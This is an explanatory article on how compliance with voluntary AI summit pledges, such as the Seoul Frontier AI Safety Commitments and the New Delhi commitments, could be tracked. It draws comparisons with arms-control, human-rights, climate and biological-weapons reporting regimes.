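# Tracking compliance with AI governance pledges between summits

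## AI summit pledges and what tracking them involves

AI summit pledges are public promises that governments and AI companies have made at a series of international meetings since November 2023. They are voluntary, and no official body checks whether anyone has kept them. Tracking compliance means deciding what a promise requires and comparing that with what the government or company did. The AI summits have no procedures of their own for this, unlike climate agreements, arms control and human-rights treaties, which have long had them. Most existing tracking comes from outside groups.

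### The summits and their pledges

The United Kingdom held the first summit at Bletchley Park, and meetings in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. Geneva will host the fifth on 21 and 22 June 2027 (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026), and the United Arab Emirates is to host the sixth in 2028 (Swissinfo, 2026). *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) compares the declarations from the four summits so far and the governments that endorsed them.

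| Summit | Governments and organisations endorsing | Main government pledges | Company pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Identify shared risks from the most advanced AI; build national policies to match; support a research network | Allow government testing of new models before release |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Create or expand AI safety institutes and connect them | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (16 companies at first) |
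| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Cooperate on sustainable and inclusive AI | Deadline for the safety frameworks promised at Seoul |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 92 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development | Cooperate voluntarily on access to AI, skills and trustworthy systems | New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments (13 companies) |
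| Geneva, June 2027 | Still to come | Still to come | Deadline for the usage data promised at New Delhi |

Most of the government pledges are loosely worded. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participants resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation and to build risk-based policies, while recognising that national approaches might differ. The only future date it gives is 2024, for their next meeting. It would be hard to show whether any of the 28 countries had kept such a promise.

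Summit declarations have also come to mention AI safety less. Singh and colleagues counted fifteen references to it in the Bletchley declaration, fourteen in the Seoul one, six in the Paris statement and none in the New Delhi declaration, which refers to secure and trusted AI instead. Each host sets its own agenda, so a pledge from one summit can drop out of official discussion at the next without anyone withdrawing it.

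The list of endorsers also changes from one summit to the next. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to endorse the Paris statement; the British government objected that it lacked clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. Both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did China and Russia. Even for a single declaration, the number of endorsers depends on the date. Construction World's *More Countries Join New Delhi Declaration On AI Impact* (2026) gives 88 countries and organisations on 21 February 2026 and 91 after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined. Singh and colleagues give a figure slightly above 91.

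### What companies promised at Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are much more specific than the declarations. Sixteen companies agreed to them in May 2024. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, according to an MLex (2025) report on an update to the British government's list.

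The central duty in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) was for companies to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess severe risks from its most capable models and what it will do about them. The full text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces, has eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes.

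Under the outcome on risk management, companies promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promised to set thresholds at which they would consider severe risks intolerable unless reduced. A threshold might be the point at which a model could give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Companies have to explain how they chose their thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, describe the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds, and set out what they will do if a model reaches one. Their strongest promise is that, "in the extreme", they will not develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

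How much that promise binds a company depends on its thresholds, which it sets itself. Trusted actors, including home governments "as appropriate", are supposed to have a say, but the text doesn't limit how high a threshold can be. A company could therefore choose one that no foreseeable model would reach and still keep the promise. Under the text, it should also be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, so an outside reader has at least one thing to test.

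Under the outcome on accountability, companies promised to follow their own risk commitments, assign roles and responsibilities for doing so, and provide enough resources.

Under the outcome on transparency, the companies promised to report publicly on how they were carrying out these commitments, with two exceptions. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". It should still share the withheld details with trusted actors such as its home government, as appropriate. The company itself decides when an exception applies, so an outsider who finds no account of a risk assessment cannot tell whether the company kept the assessment confidential or never carried it out. Companies must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders help judge their risks, their frameworks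 and their adherence to those frameworks. Read literally, this allows a company to comply by stating that no outsider takes part.

Two further provisions affect how compliance can be checked. Companies may change their approach as the science develops if they publish the change and their reasons. The commitments also cover only frontier AI, defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so a signatory whose models had fallen behind could argue that much of the text no longer applied to it. Alongside the eight paragraphs, the companies affirmed a list of existing good practices, such as testing by outside attackers and protection of unreleased models. Much of this list had appeared in the voluntary commitments that AI companies gave the White House in 2023.

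### What companies promised at New Delhi

In the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, companies pledge to publish anonymised, aggregated statistics on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. According to Kumar (2026), in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*, they may do this directly or through international collaborations. The companies also pledge to work on tools and benchmarks for evaluating AI across languages and cultures, including in regions that current tests cover poorly.

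The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) gives the next summit, in practice June 2027, as the deadline for the usage statistics. It expects companies to describe their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, a scheme for voluntary company reports. It attaches no separate test to the language pledge. A tracker could establish fairly easily whether a company had published usage statistics, but whether it had "strengthened" its multilingual evaluations is less clear-cut, because that depends on where the company started.

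Seven of the eleven New Delhi signatories that The Asia Group names, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had also signed at Seoul. The New Delhi text did not replace their earlier promises, and it contains nothing on thresholds or on withholding a dangerous model. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, complained in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) that risks from child safety to loss of control were discussed informally at the summit but left out of the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more positive and thought it a good sign that there were any commitments at all. Trackers may therefore find that a company has fully kept its New Delhi pledge but has a poor record on its Seoul pledge, which deals with severe risk.

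### Compliance, effect and selection

Compliance is how closely a government's or company's actions match its pledge, whatever the reason. A pledge's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. People often confuse the two and treat a high rate of compliance as proof that a pledge worked.

Suppose a company published a safety framework in late 2023, signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and left the framework unchanged. If the framework met the terms, the company complied with the commitment to publish from the day it signed. The pledge did not cause that compliance, because the company had already published the framework.

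*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, dates the first published policies to September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with such policies, all of them among the twenty signatories of the Seoul pledge. By that count, 60 per cent of signatories had met the basic duty to publish, leaving aside the deadline and the quality of the documents. Measuring the pledge's effect would require subtracting the companies that would have published anyway, and nobody can observe that number, though it would clearly include some early publishers. Later publishers may have acted because of their Seoul promise, because their competitors had published, or because they were preparing for the EU's AI Act, which is binding law.

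A pledge could still have had some effect. It might have kept an early publisher from abandoning its framework later, or led it to add thresholds that the first version lacked. Estimating the effect requires comparing what happened on each duty with what would have happened without the pledge, which cannot be observed.

Comparing signatories with non-signatories can overstate a pledge's effect because of a selection effect, in which those who pledge or report are those who would have complied anyway. Suppose that only ten of twenty companies plan to publish a framework, and that those ten then sign a pledge to do so. All the signatories publish and none of the others do, but this gap of 100 percentage points would have existed without the pledge.

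Governments similarly choose whether to sign, and they also shape the text beforehand. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* connects the American endorsement at New Delhi with the declaration's references to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks. The head of the American delegation repeated there that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Nearly every government can sign a declaration that asks little and then comply with it. Reporting is also self-selected, because a company with good news has more reason to fill in a voluntary questionnaire than one with bad news. Before-and-after comparisons of the same company help somewhat, since they take its starting point into account, but something else may have changed in the same months.

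### The steps of a tracking system

A tracking system starts by defining what counts as compliance. For the Seoul commitments, this means turning a phrase such as "publishing a safety framework" into indicators, which are specific questions with stated criteria. Trackers have to decide, preferably before they assess any company, whether a two-page statement of principles counts and whether the four companies that joined in the week before the Paris summit had the same deadline as the original sixteen.

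The tracker then collects reports, usually self-reports in which the party that made the pledge describes its own compliance. The next step is verification, which means checking a claim against evidence that the claimant does not control. For example, if a company reports that it tested a model before release, a government institute that ran its own tests could verify the claim. Independent experts or other governments then review the evidence and question the party concerned. Scoring turns their conclusions into a grade, a ranking or a finding of breach.

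The remaining steps are meant to change behaviour. Publicity and criticism put pressure on the party. Consequences go further and penalise it, for example with a fine or the loss of a contract. Finally, the parties revise the pledge because it proved too weak or vague, or because the technology has changed.

In practice, tracking systems leave steps out. An outside group can score published documents without any right to inspect a company, and a government can impose a penalty without publishing a score. Some omissions are harmless, but if a score rests on unverified self-reports, a company may score well by writing a good report, whether or not it kept its pledges.

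### Who does this for the AI summits

Nobody officially tracks compliance with AI summit pledges. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, found that the summit series has no central secretariat, no formal monitoring and no accountability framework that follows promises from one summit to the next. Each host government organises its summit and then hands over to the next host. Even the lists of signatories stay with the host that obtained the pledge. The British government updates the Seoul list, and Indian officials updated the New Delhi one.

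According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a federal department leads preparations for the summit, and the summit's delegate, former CERN director Fabiola Gianotti, coordinates them. The Council wants partnerships and initiatives that last beyond the summit, but it announced no procedure for checking earlier pledges.

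*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Oxford Martin School at the University of Oxford, argued that the series should move from improvised meetings to a formal structure. It examined how the series should choose hosts, participants and agendas, how often it should meet and what kind of secretariat it needed. A follow-up with the same title (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, July 2026) found that the secretariat was still ad hoc and that hosts still set the agendas. It again argued for a durable secretariat and two tracks of participation, with separate technical meetings so that the growing public events would not crowd out work on the most advanced AI.

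A secretariat could keep an authoritative list of pledges and deadlines and ask for reports, which is more than the summit series has now. That alone would not amount to monitoring. The secretariat would need governments' consent to verify compliance or criticise failures, and Singh and colleagues judge that the countries leading in AI have little interest in a global watchdog.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit with more than 150 partner organisations, has made the most direct attempt to fill the gap. Just after the New Delhi summit, it promised in *Building Momentum* to track progress on past and future summit commitments and to state "exactly where we stand on implementation". On 6 July 2026, during the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, it announced two tools (Partnership on AI, 2026). The Global AI Progress Hub is a platform where organisations document their own actions, progress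 and impact, and it will begin to track actions arising from summits. An annual report will assess the resulting record.

The chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, said the field lacked "a verified, shared baseline" of good practice. However, the hub's entries are self-reports from organisations that accepted an invitation, so the selection problem applies to them too, and the announcement included no method for verifying them. Partners also help fund the work. The hub's usefulness will therefore depend largely on the annual report, and on whether its assessors look beyond what organisations submit and record which companies submit nothing. Partnership on AI plans to open the hub to the public in spring 2027, shortly before the Geneva summit and the deadline for the New Delhi usage data.

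## Turning a pledge into questions that can be checked

Two independent reviewers can apply an indicator the same way only if it specifies who must act, what they must do, by when, and what evidence is enough. Summit pledges rarely specify all four, so trackers have to decide the missing details themselves.

The voluntary commitments that AI companies gave the White House in 2023 illustrate the problem well, because researchers have scored them line by line and much of their content reappears in the Seoul commitments. In the fourth of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies promised to reward outsiders who report weaknesses in AI systems. They could set up new bounties, contests or prizes, or they could add AI systems to their existing bug bounty programmes, which pay people for reporting security flaws.

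That passage makes the action fairly clear but sets no deadline. The commitments simply take effect immediately and last until regulation covers the same issues. It is also unclear what evidence would be enough and who must act. Where the July 2023 text mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, and it lists GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. A signatory that never built a more powerful model could argue that it owed nothing under those passages. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that when eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. This brought in companies well behind the frontier.

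### Thirty indicators for eight commitments

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 signatories. The team based each indicator on an excerpt of the White House text and added its own criteria. For internal red-teaming, in which a company's staff attack its system to find weaknesses, the company had to distinguish its own exercises from outside ones and cover misuse, societal risks and national security. Sharing information with government counted only if the information was not already public and the company used a lasting channel, two conditions that are not in the White House text. Testimony to the Senate therefore did not count. Meta had cited its published material about its models as proof of information sharing, but the team gave it no credit for that material.

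The team used only what companies had published by 31 December 2024, leaving out press reports, leaks and outside analysis. They read each company's main documents, then ran an automated search for every pair of company and indicator and reviewed the results by hand. Two authors scored each pair separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6 per cent. The whole team discussed the rest. Two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time, so the criteria left considerable room for judgement. The team also refined the criteria during scoring as disagreements arose, so no company could have known the final criteria in advance.

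OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, in July 2024, while every other company had signed at least fifteen months before it. The average was 53 per cent in the abstract of the revised preprint, the source of the other figures here. It was 52 per cent in the version that Wang and colleagues published in conference proceedings in October 2025.

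| White House commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance of audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outside reports of weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% |

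Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The preprint reports an average score of 17 per cent for protecting them, with 11 companies at zero, but its detailed score table gives 23 per cent and ten zeros. The figures differ because of how Palantir, a data-analysis company, is scored. The table gives it full marks by default because the team did not consider it a frontier developer, while the lower average counts it as zero. Leaving Palantir out would give an average of 18 per cent. Defaults also contributed to the high score for watermarking, because companies that make no audio or image models received those points automatically. The seven companies that do make them averaged 84 per cent.

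Splitting a commitment into separate indicators can change its meaning. The White House text on bug bounties offers two ways to comply, joined by "or", but the team scored each as a separate indicator. Adobe met the commitment as written by adding its AI systems to an existing programme, but received one point out of two. Eight of the 16 companies had done at least one of the two, so a single indicator that accepted either would have produced an average of 50 per cent instead of 34.

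The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, compared with 42.5 per cent for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business already fitted the commitments better. That would be a selection effect, and the scores cannot separate it from any effect of signing. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, also scored much higher than non-members, but a small part of that gap arose because the rubric awarded points for membership on two information-sharing indicators.

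### Missing evidence and the meaning of zero

A company received zero on an indicator if the search found no documents or only insufficient ones, so a zero does not show that the company did nothing. For example, Salesforce had reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for them because it had not shown that they covered the listed risks. A company with strict security for its model weights may also have good reason not to publish the details, since they could help thieves.

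Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish the information the team was looking for, and that some may have kept their word without leaving public evidence. They defend relying on companies' own publications because the commitments were public and prominent, and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. This approach also lets each company control its score. For each weight-security indicator, at least one company had published enough to meet it, so others could probably disclose more without harm.

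This is a good argument for asking companies to disclose more, but a zero still doesn't show that a company broke its promise. The 17 per cent average for weight security is a better measure of how much companies had disclosed than of how well they protected their weights. The scores also can't be treated as a minimum estimate of compliance, because some points were easy to earn. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partnered with child-safety organisations, although the team noted that encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

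The team recommends that future commitments specify what evidence would show completion and match duties to each company's role. Companies could also publish a report six months after signing, explaining what they had done for each commitment and whether they had changed anything because of it. Reporting on changes would give trackers some information about the commitments' effects, though it would come from the companies themselves.

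### Counting rules in an arms treaty

In arms control, the parties usually settle the definitions before they sign. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads, along with 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. They had seven years from the treaty's entry into force to meet the limits. The *New START Treaty* also contains rules for counting these weapons.

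For missiles, New START counted the re-entry vehicles mounted on each one. Each re-entry vehicle protects a single warhead as it comes back through the atmosphere. The earlier START I treaty had assigned a number of warheads to each missile and bomber, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains. The newer rule was closer to what the parties wanted to limit, but checking it required looking at the missiles themselves, which the treaty's inspections made possible.

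The rule for heavy bombers was much cruder. Each deployed bomber counted as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) called this a "fake" counting rule because American and Russian bombers could carry about 6 to 20 weapons each. Fifty bombers with ten weapons apiece would count as 50 warheads, leaving 450 outside the limit. A country could also use the room this left under the limit to put more warheads on fast ballistic missiles.

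Crews normally keep bomber weapons in storage, so an inspector who looked inside an aircraft would find nothing to count, according to an explanation that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation relayed in 2010. The parties therefore accepted a less accurate number that both could check. As a result, a country could comply with the warhead limit while having many more usable weapons than the limit. Trackers of AI pledges make a similar choice when they count published safety frameworks because they cannot observe safety practices.

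New START also used physical events with dates to define when a weapon began to count. A missile counted from the moment it first left the factory, a silo from the first time its door was installed and closed, and a bomber from the first time its airframe came out of the assembly building. The Seoul commitments require a risk assessment before a company deploys a model, but they don't define deployment. A company may give a model to its own staff, then to a few customers and finally to the public, so a tracker has to choose which of these steps counts as deployment.

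### Structure, process and outcome

Many human-rights obligations are as broad as anything in a summit declaration. The right to health, for example, sets no numerical limit for states to meet. The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) therefore developed a general method for building indicators. When it proposed the method, OHCHR (2006) cautioned that states might not accept quantitative indicators in their reports unless the indicators met certain conditions. The treaty bodies, the committees of independent experts that review how states carry out UN human-rights treaties, endorsed the method in June 2008 (OHCHR, 2011).

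The method in OHCHR's *Human Rights Indicators* (2012) divides a right into its main attributes and assigns a cluster of indicators to each, according to *UN Publishes Guide for Measuring Human Rights* (2013). Structural indicators cover a state's formal acceptance of a duty, including the treaties it has ratified and the laws and institutions it has set up. Process indicators cover what the state does to carry out that duty, and outcome indicators cover what people experience. For maternal health, these might be a national policy, the share of births with a skilled attendant, and the maternal death rate.

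Checking policy, delivery and outcomes separately shows where implementation stops. A state with a good maternal health policy but few skilled birth attendants has a different problem from one with many attendants but a high maternal death rate. Governments also have less direct control over outcomes, since poverty or war can raise maternal deaths even while the health service improves. A poor outcome is therefore weaker evidence of a broken promise than a missing law is.

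The same division works for companies. Whether an AI company has a safety framework is a question of structure, and whether it ran the promised tests is a question of process. Outcomes are harder to check. The Seoul commitments are meant to prevent severe harm, but a year without a catastrophe could reflect good safeguards, models too weak to cause one, or luck. The White House rubric also has almost nothing on outcomes. Its indicators on privacy and child safety, for example, measured the steps companies had taken, not whether users were any safer.

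### Climate targets that resist comparison

Under the Paris Agreement, each government sets its own target in a nationally determined contribution (NDC), a climate plan that it renews every five years. *Further guidance in relation to the mitigation section of decision 1/CP.21* (2018), which the parties to the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) adopted, contains common rules for how each government must describe its target.

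From its second NDC onwards, a government has to give a starting year, the measured value in that year, and a numerical target. It must also give start and end dates and say whether the target applies to one year or several. It has to list the gases and economic sectors covered, the assumptions and methods behind the figures, and the circumstances in which it might revise the starting values. When it accounts for its progress, it must keep its definitions and methods consistent, report any changes, and continue to include any source of emissions it has already included.

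With this information, an outsider can usually work out what a government promised. Comparing two governments' promises is harder, because the rules require the details only "as applicable" and don't specify the type of target. Some countries promise to cut their total emissions, while others promise to limit emissions intensity, which is emissions per unit of economic output. If a country promises to cut its intensity by 40 per cent and does so while its economy grows by half, its total emissions fall by 10 per cent (0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9). If its economy doubles, it can keep the same promise while its total emissions rise by 20 per cent. Ranking that target against another country's absolute cut requires a forecast of economic growth, and the ranking can change with the forecast.

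Conditional targets can also leave it unclear what a government has promised. A government might promise a 20 per cent cut from its own resources and 35 per cent if it receives foreign finance. If half the money arrives, the text may not specify which figure applies, and donors and recipients may disagree about what counts as finance. The country will look less ambitious to an analyst who compares only unconditional targets than to one who assumes full support. The parties plan to begin reviewing the guidance in 2027 and to decide on any changes in 2028.

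Some AI companies' safety frameworks contain similarly movable targets. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve frameworks and found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. If the whole industry becomes less careful, such a company can relax its standards without breaking its framework. The usage statistics that companies promised at New Delhi could also be hard to compare, because one company might count conversations while another counts users or leaves out business customers. A short list of required details, like the one for NDCs, would at least make those differences visible before the June 2027 deadline.

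### The Seoul threshold promise as five indicators

The Seoul promise on intolerable risks is specific enough to split up in the same way. Its duties appear in two paragraphs of the full text at AGORA. The indicators below are one way to divide them, with the opening of the Paris summit as the deadline for publication.

| Indicator | Evidence that would settle it | Can public documents settle it? |
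|---|---|---|
| By 10 February 2025, had the company published a severe-risk threshold that an outsider could test? | The dated safety framework | Yes |
| Did the framework explain how the company chose its thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations? | The dated safety framework | Yes |
| Did trusted outsiders, such as the home government, contribute to the thresholds? | Confirmation from the outsiders | Sometimes |
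| Did the company assess each frontier model against the thresholds before deploying it? | Dated test records and the deployment decision | Usually only the company's claim |
| Did the company hold back every model whose risks it could not keep below the thresholds? | Internal assessments of released and unreleased models | No |

Even when public documents can settle a question, someone has to decide how strictly to judge the answer. An outsider can test a threshold more easily if it is based on whether a model can help a novice through particular steps in making a weapon than if it only refers to "severe harm". Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, partly because companies left words such as "severe" and "acceptable" undefined. But their standard came from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power,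 and companies had to state the probability and severity of harm to meet it. Under the Seoul text, companies can also use thresholds based on what a model can do, so a company could do badly by the stricter standard and still have kept this part of its Seoul promise.

For the eight signatories that had no framework in late 2025, the answers to the first two questions are no. These eight included all three Chinese companies, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). If one of the eight replies that its models are not at the frontier, the tracker needs a rule for deciding which models count as frontier, preferably one it published before the company replied.

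The question about outside contributions is harder to answer. If a framework doesn't mention any consultation, the company may have consulted no one, or it may have consulted officials who wanted to stay anonymous. A government institute could confirm that a particular company consulted it, but silence from the institute would not prove that the company didn't.

Companies often publish test results when they release a model, which is some evidence that they assessed it. The results alone don't show that the company ran the tests before deciding to deploy, or that it compared the results with the thresholds. A company can also withhold details under the Seoul exceptions for security and commercial secrets.

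The promise to hold back a dangerous model is the most important of the five and the hardest for outsiders to observe. Until a model triggers it, the company can neither keep nor break it, and giving credit for it would again award marks by default, as happened when Palantir got full marks for weight security. The public may never hear about a model the company cancels, and when it releases one, outsiders can't tell from the release alone whether the risks were below the threshold or the company ignored its own findings.

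How a tracker treats unknowns can therefore decide the score. If missing evidence counts as zero, a company that did everything it promised but published only its framework gets two points out of five. If the tracker instead drops every question that public documents cannot settle, a company that published an equally good framework and then ignored it gets two out of two. Recording "unknown" and "not triggered" as separate answers avoids both results, but makes the score harder to quote. Someone would need access to company records to replace the unknowns with answers. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes giving that job to an independent reviewer, who would assess whether a company follows its own framework.

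## Reports written by the governments and companies being tracked

Most tracking systems start with self-reports, because the party that made a pledge usually knows best what it has done. Someone has to write a template, set a deadline, publish the reports and decide what to do when a party doesn't submit one. Three treaty systems and one AI scheme handle these steps as follows.

| | UN human-rights treaties | Paris Agreement | Biological Weapons Convention | Hiroshima AI code of conduct |
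|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Every state that joins | Every party, with leeway for the poorest countries and small islands | Every state that joins | Organisations that choose to |
| Contents | Laws, statistics and practice | Emissions, progress on the NDC, climate finance | Laboratories, defence programmes, disease outbreaks, vaccine plants | Practices under the code's 11 actions |
| Deadline | Varies; every four years for torture | Every two years, from 31 December 2024 | 15 April each year | 15 April 2025 for the first round, now rolling |
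| Publication | Public | Public | Each state chooses | Public |
| If a report is missing | Reminders, then sometimes a review without it | A committee takes up the matter but cannot punish | No formal response | No stated penalty |

### State reports to UN treaty bodies

A state that joins a UN human-rights treaty must submit its first report within one or two years and further reports at regular intervals, according to OHCHR (2018). Under the Convention against Torture, the first report is due after one year and later ones at least every four years. Governments describe their laws and give figures on allegations, investigations and prosecutions. The treaty body then questions government representatives about the report and issues recommendations.

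Many reports come late or not at all. At the end of 2017, 25 of the torture convention's 162 parties had never submitted a first report, and another 37 owed at least one later report (Creamer and Simmons, 2019, *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*). The other 100 parties, or 62 per cent, were up to date. Somalia's first report was 26 years late.

Records from September 2025 for the convention on racial discrimination show similar delays. CERD, the committee that oversees the convention, listed a Ugandan report that was due in 2005 and arrived in 2025. It combined the country's eleventh to nineteenth reports. Algeria owed five reports, the oldest due in March 2021, and Angola had not sent its first. A count of overdue reports can be misleading because committees accept combined reports. Uganda cleared nine with one document that was twenty years late.

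For a long time, a state could avoid review by never reporting. In 2014 the UN Committee against Torture took up the oldest cases, sending special reminders to Cabo Verde and Seychelles, whose first reports had been overdue since 1993. It has since begun to review some states without a report. This gives governments some reason to report, because those that don't lose the chance to present their own account first.

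The committees also need time and money to read the reports they receive. The Human Rights Committee, which oversees the treaty on civil and political rights, could not meet in autumn 2025 because of the UN's financial crisis. At its next session, in March 2026, it adopted conclusions on five countries, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes One Hundred and Forty-Fifth Session* (2026). The treaty has 175 parties, so at that pace the committee would need 35 sessions to review each one once. Even if every overdue report arrived now, many would wait years to be reviewed. Civil-society groups told the UN in ISHR's *At a crossroads* (2026) that the whole human-rights system was in "profound crisis".

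### Climate reports and biological weapons declarations

Under the Paris Agreement, governments submit biennial transparency reports. Each report lists the country's greenhouse gas emissions and describes its progress towards its nationally determined contribution (NDC). Developed countries must also report the finance they have provided to other countries. Governments enter most of the figures in common tables, which makes the reports easier to compare. Experts then review the reports.

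The first reports were due by 31 December 2024, and fewer than half of the 195 parties met the deadline. More reports arrived during 2025. The second round is due by 31 December 2026. The least developed countries and small island states may report at their own discretion, so a missing report is not always a breach. For other parties, the agreement's compliance committee raises a missing report with the government. The committee can offer advice or help with a plan, but it cannot impose penalties.

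The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing or possessing biological weapons but has no inspectorate. Its members agreed in 1986 to exchange information each year and expanded the exchange in 1991. Each government submits a declaration, known as a confidence-building measure, that lists its high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, relevant laws and vaccine factories. It must also say whether it ran a biological weapons programme in the past.

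In the early 2020s, only about half of the convention's members sent a declaration in a given year. A small UN office collects the declarations and reminds governments of the deadline, but no committee questions them about the contents. Each government decides whether to make its declaration public or share it only with other governments. A government can also tick a box on a short form for "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare", so it can submit every year and still supply very little information.

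A declaration can also be false. The Soviet Union took part in the exchange in the late 1980s while it ran a huge secret biological weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged in 1992. A tracker that counted submissions would have recorded the Soviet Union as cooperative in those years.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

AI's closest equivalent to these systems came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of large democracies began in 2023. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In 2024, the G7 asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to find ways to monitor how organisations applied the code, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in 10 countries and launched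 it on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

Organisations that report to the OECD answer questions that follow the 11 actions in the G7's Hiroshima AI code of conduct. They explain their practices and policies in areas such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD publishes the completed reports online. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* says that participating organisations appear under a Hiroshima brand on the OECD's website, but that the OECD stresses this is not an endorsement or a certificate.

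A self-written report tells outsiders how a company says it works. A company could accurately report that it tests models before release without revealing whether it tested its latest one. The submission rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* require organisations to submit a new report at least every 12 months, whereas in 2025 the OECD only encouraged annual updates. They also require organisations to attest that their answers are true to the best of their knowledge. This attestation gives a company more to lose if someone later shows that an answer was false, but it doesn't give outsiders a way to check the answers.

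The first round produced 25 reports. No fixed group of organisations owed a report, so a submission rate is hard to calculate. One option is to count how many of the companies that promised a report submitted one. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists thirteen companies that, by the launch, had promised to report. Seven of them (Anthropic, Fujitsu, Google, Microsoft, NTT, OpenAI and Salesforce) are among the reporting organisations named in Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). The other six (Amazon, KDDI, NEC, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank) are not, but Zawya's list gives only examples, so some of them may also have reported.

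The Seoul signatories are a more useful denominator for summit pledges. At least four of the twenty (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) reported in the first round. Meta, xAI, Mistral AI and the three Chinese signatories appear on neither list. The OECD accepts reports only from organisations based in jurisdictions that meet its conditions, so a tracker that published a list of non-submitters would have to separate companies that could not report from those that chose not to.

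Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed 20 of the first reports for the OECD in *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025). The respondents included technology and telecommunications companies, advisory firms, and research and educational institutions. The analysis found that many were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risks, and that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure. These findings come from self-reports by organisations that chose to take part, so they are better evidence of what careful companies consider worth reporting than of how the industry behaves. A single round of reports also can't show whether the questionnaire changed anyone's practices.

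The OECD launched version 2.0 of its reporting framework on 28 May 2026, with a simpler process meant to attract small and medium-sized firms (OECD, 2026). The new version is also open to organisations that use or supply AI systems without developing them. More than 50 companies had pledged to complete it by then, according to the OECD. If all of them do, the number of reports will at least double. Reports that arrived by 1 September 2026 will go into the OECD's next analysis. Wider participation may make the total number of reports less informative about severe risks, because new reports from small software firms would raise it without adding any frontier developers.

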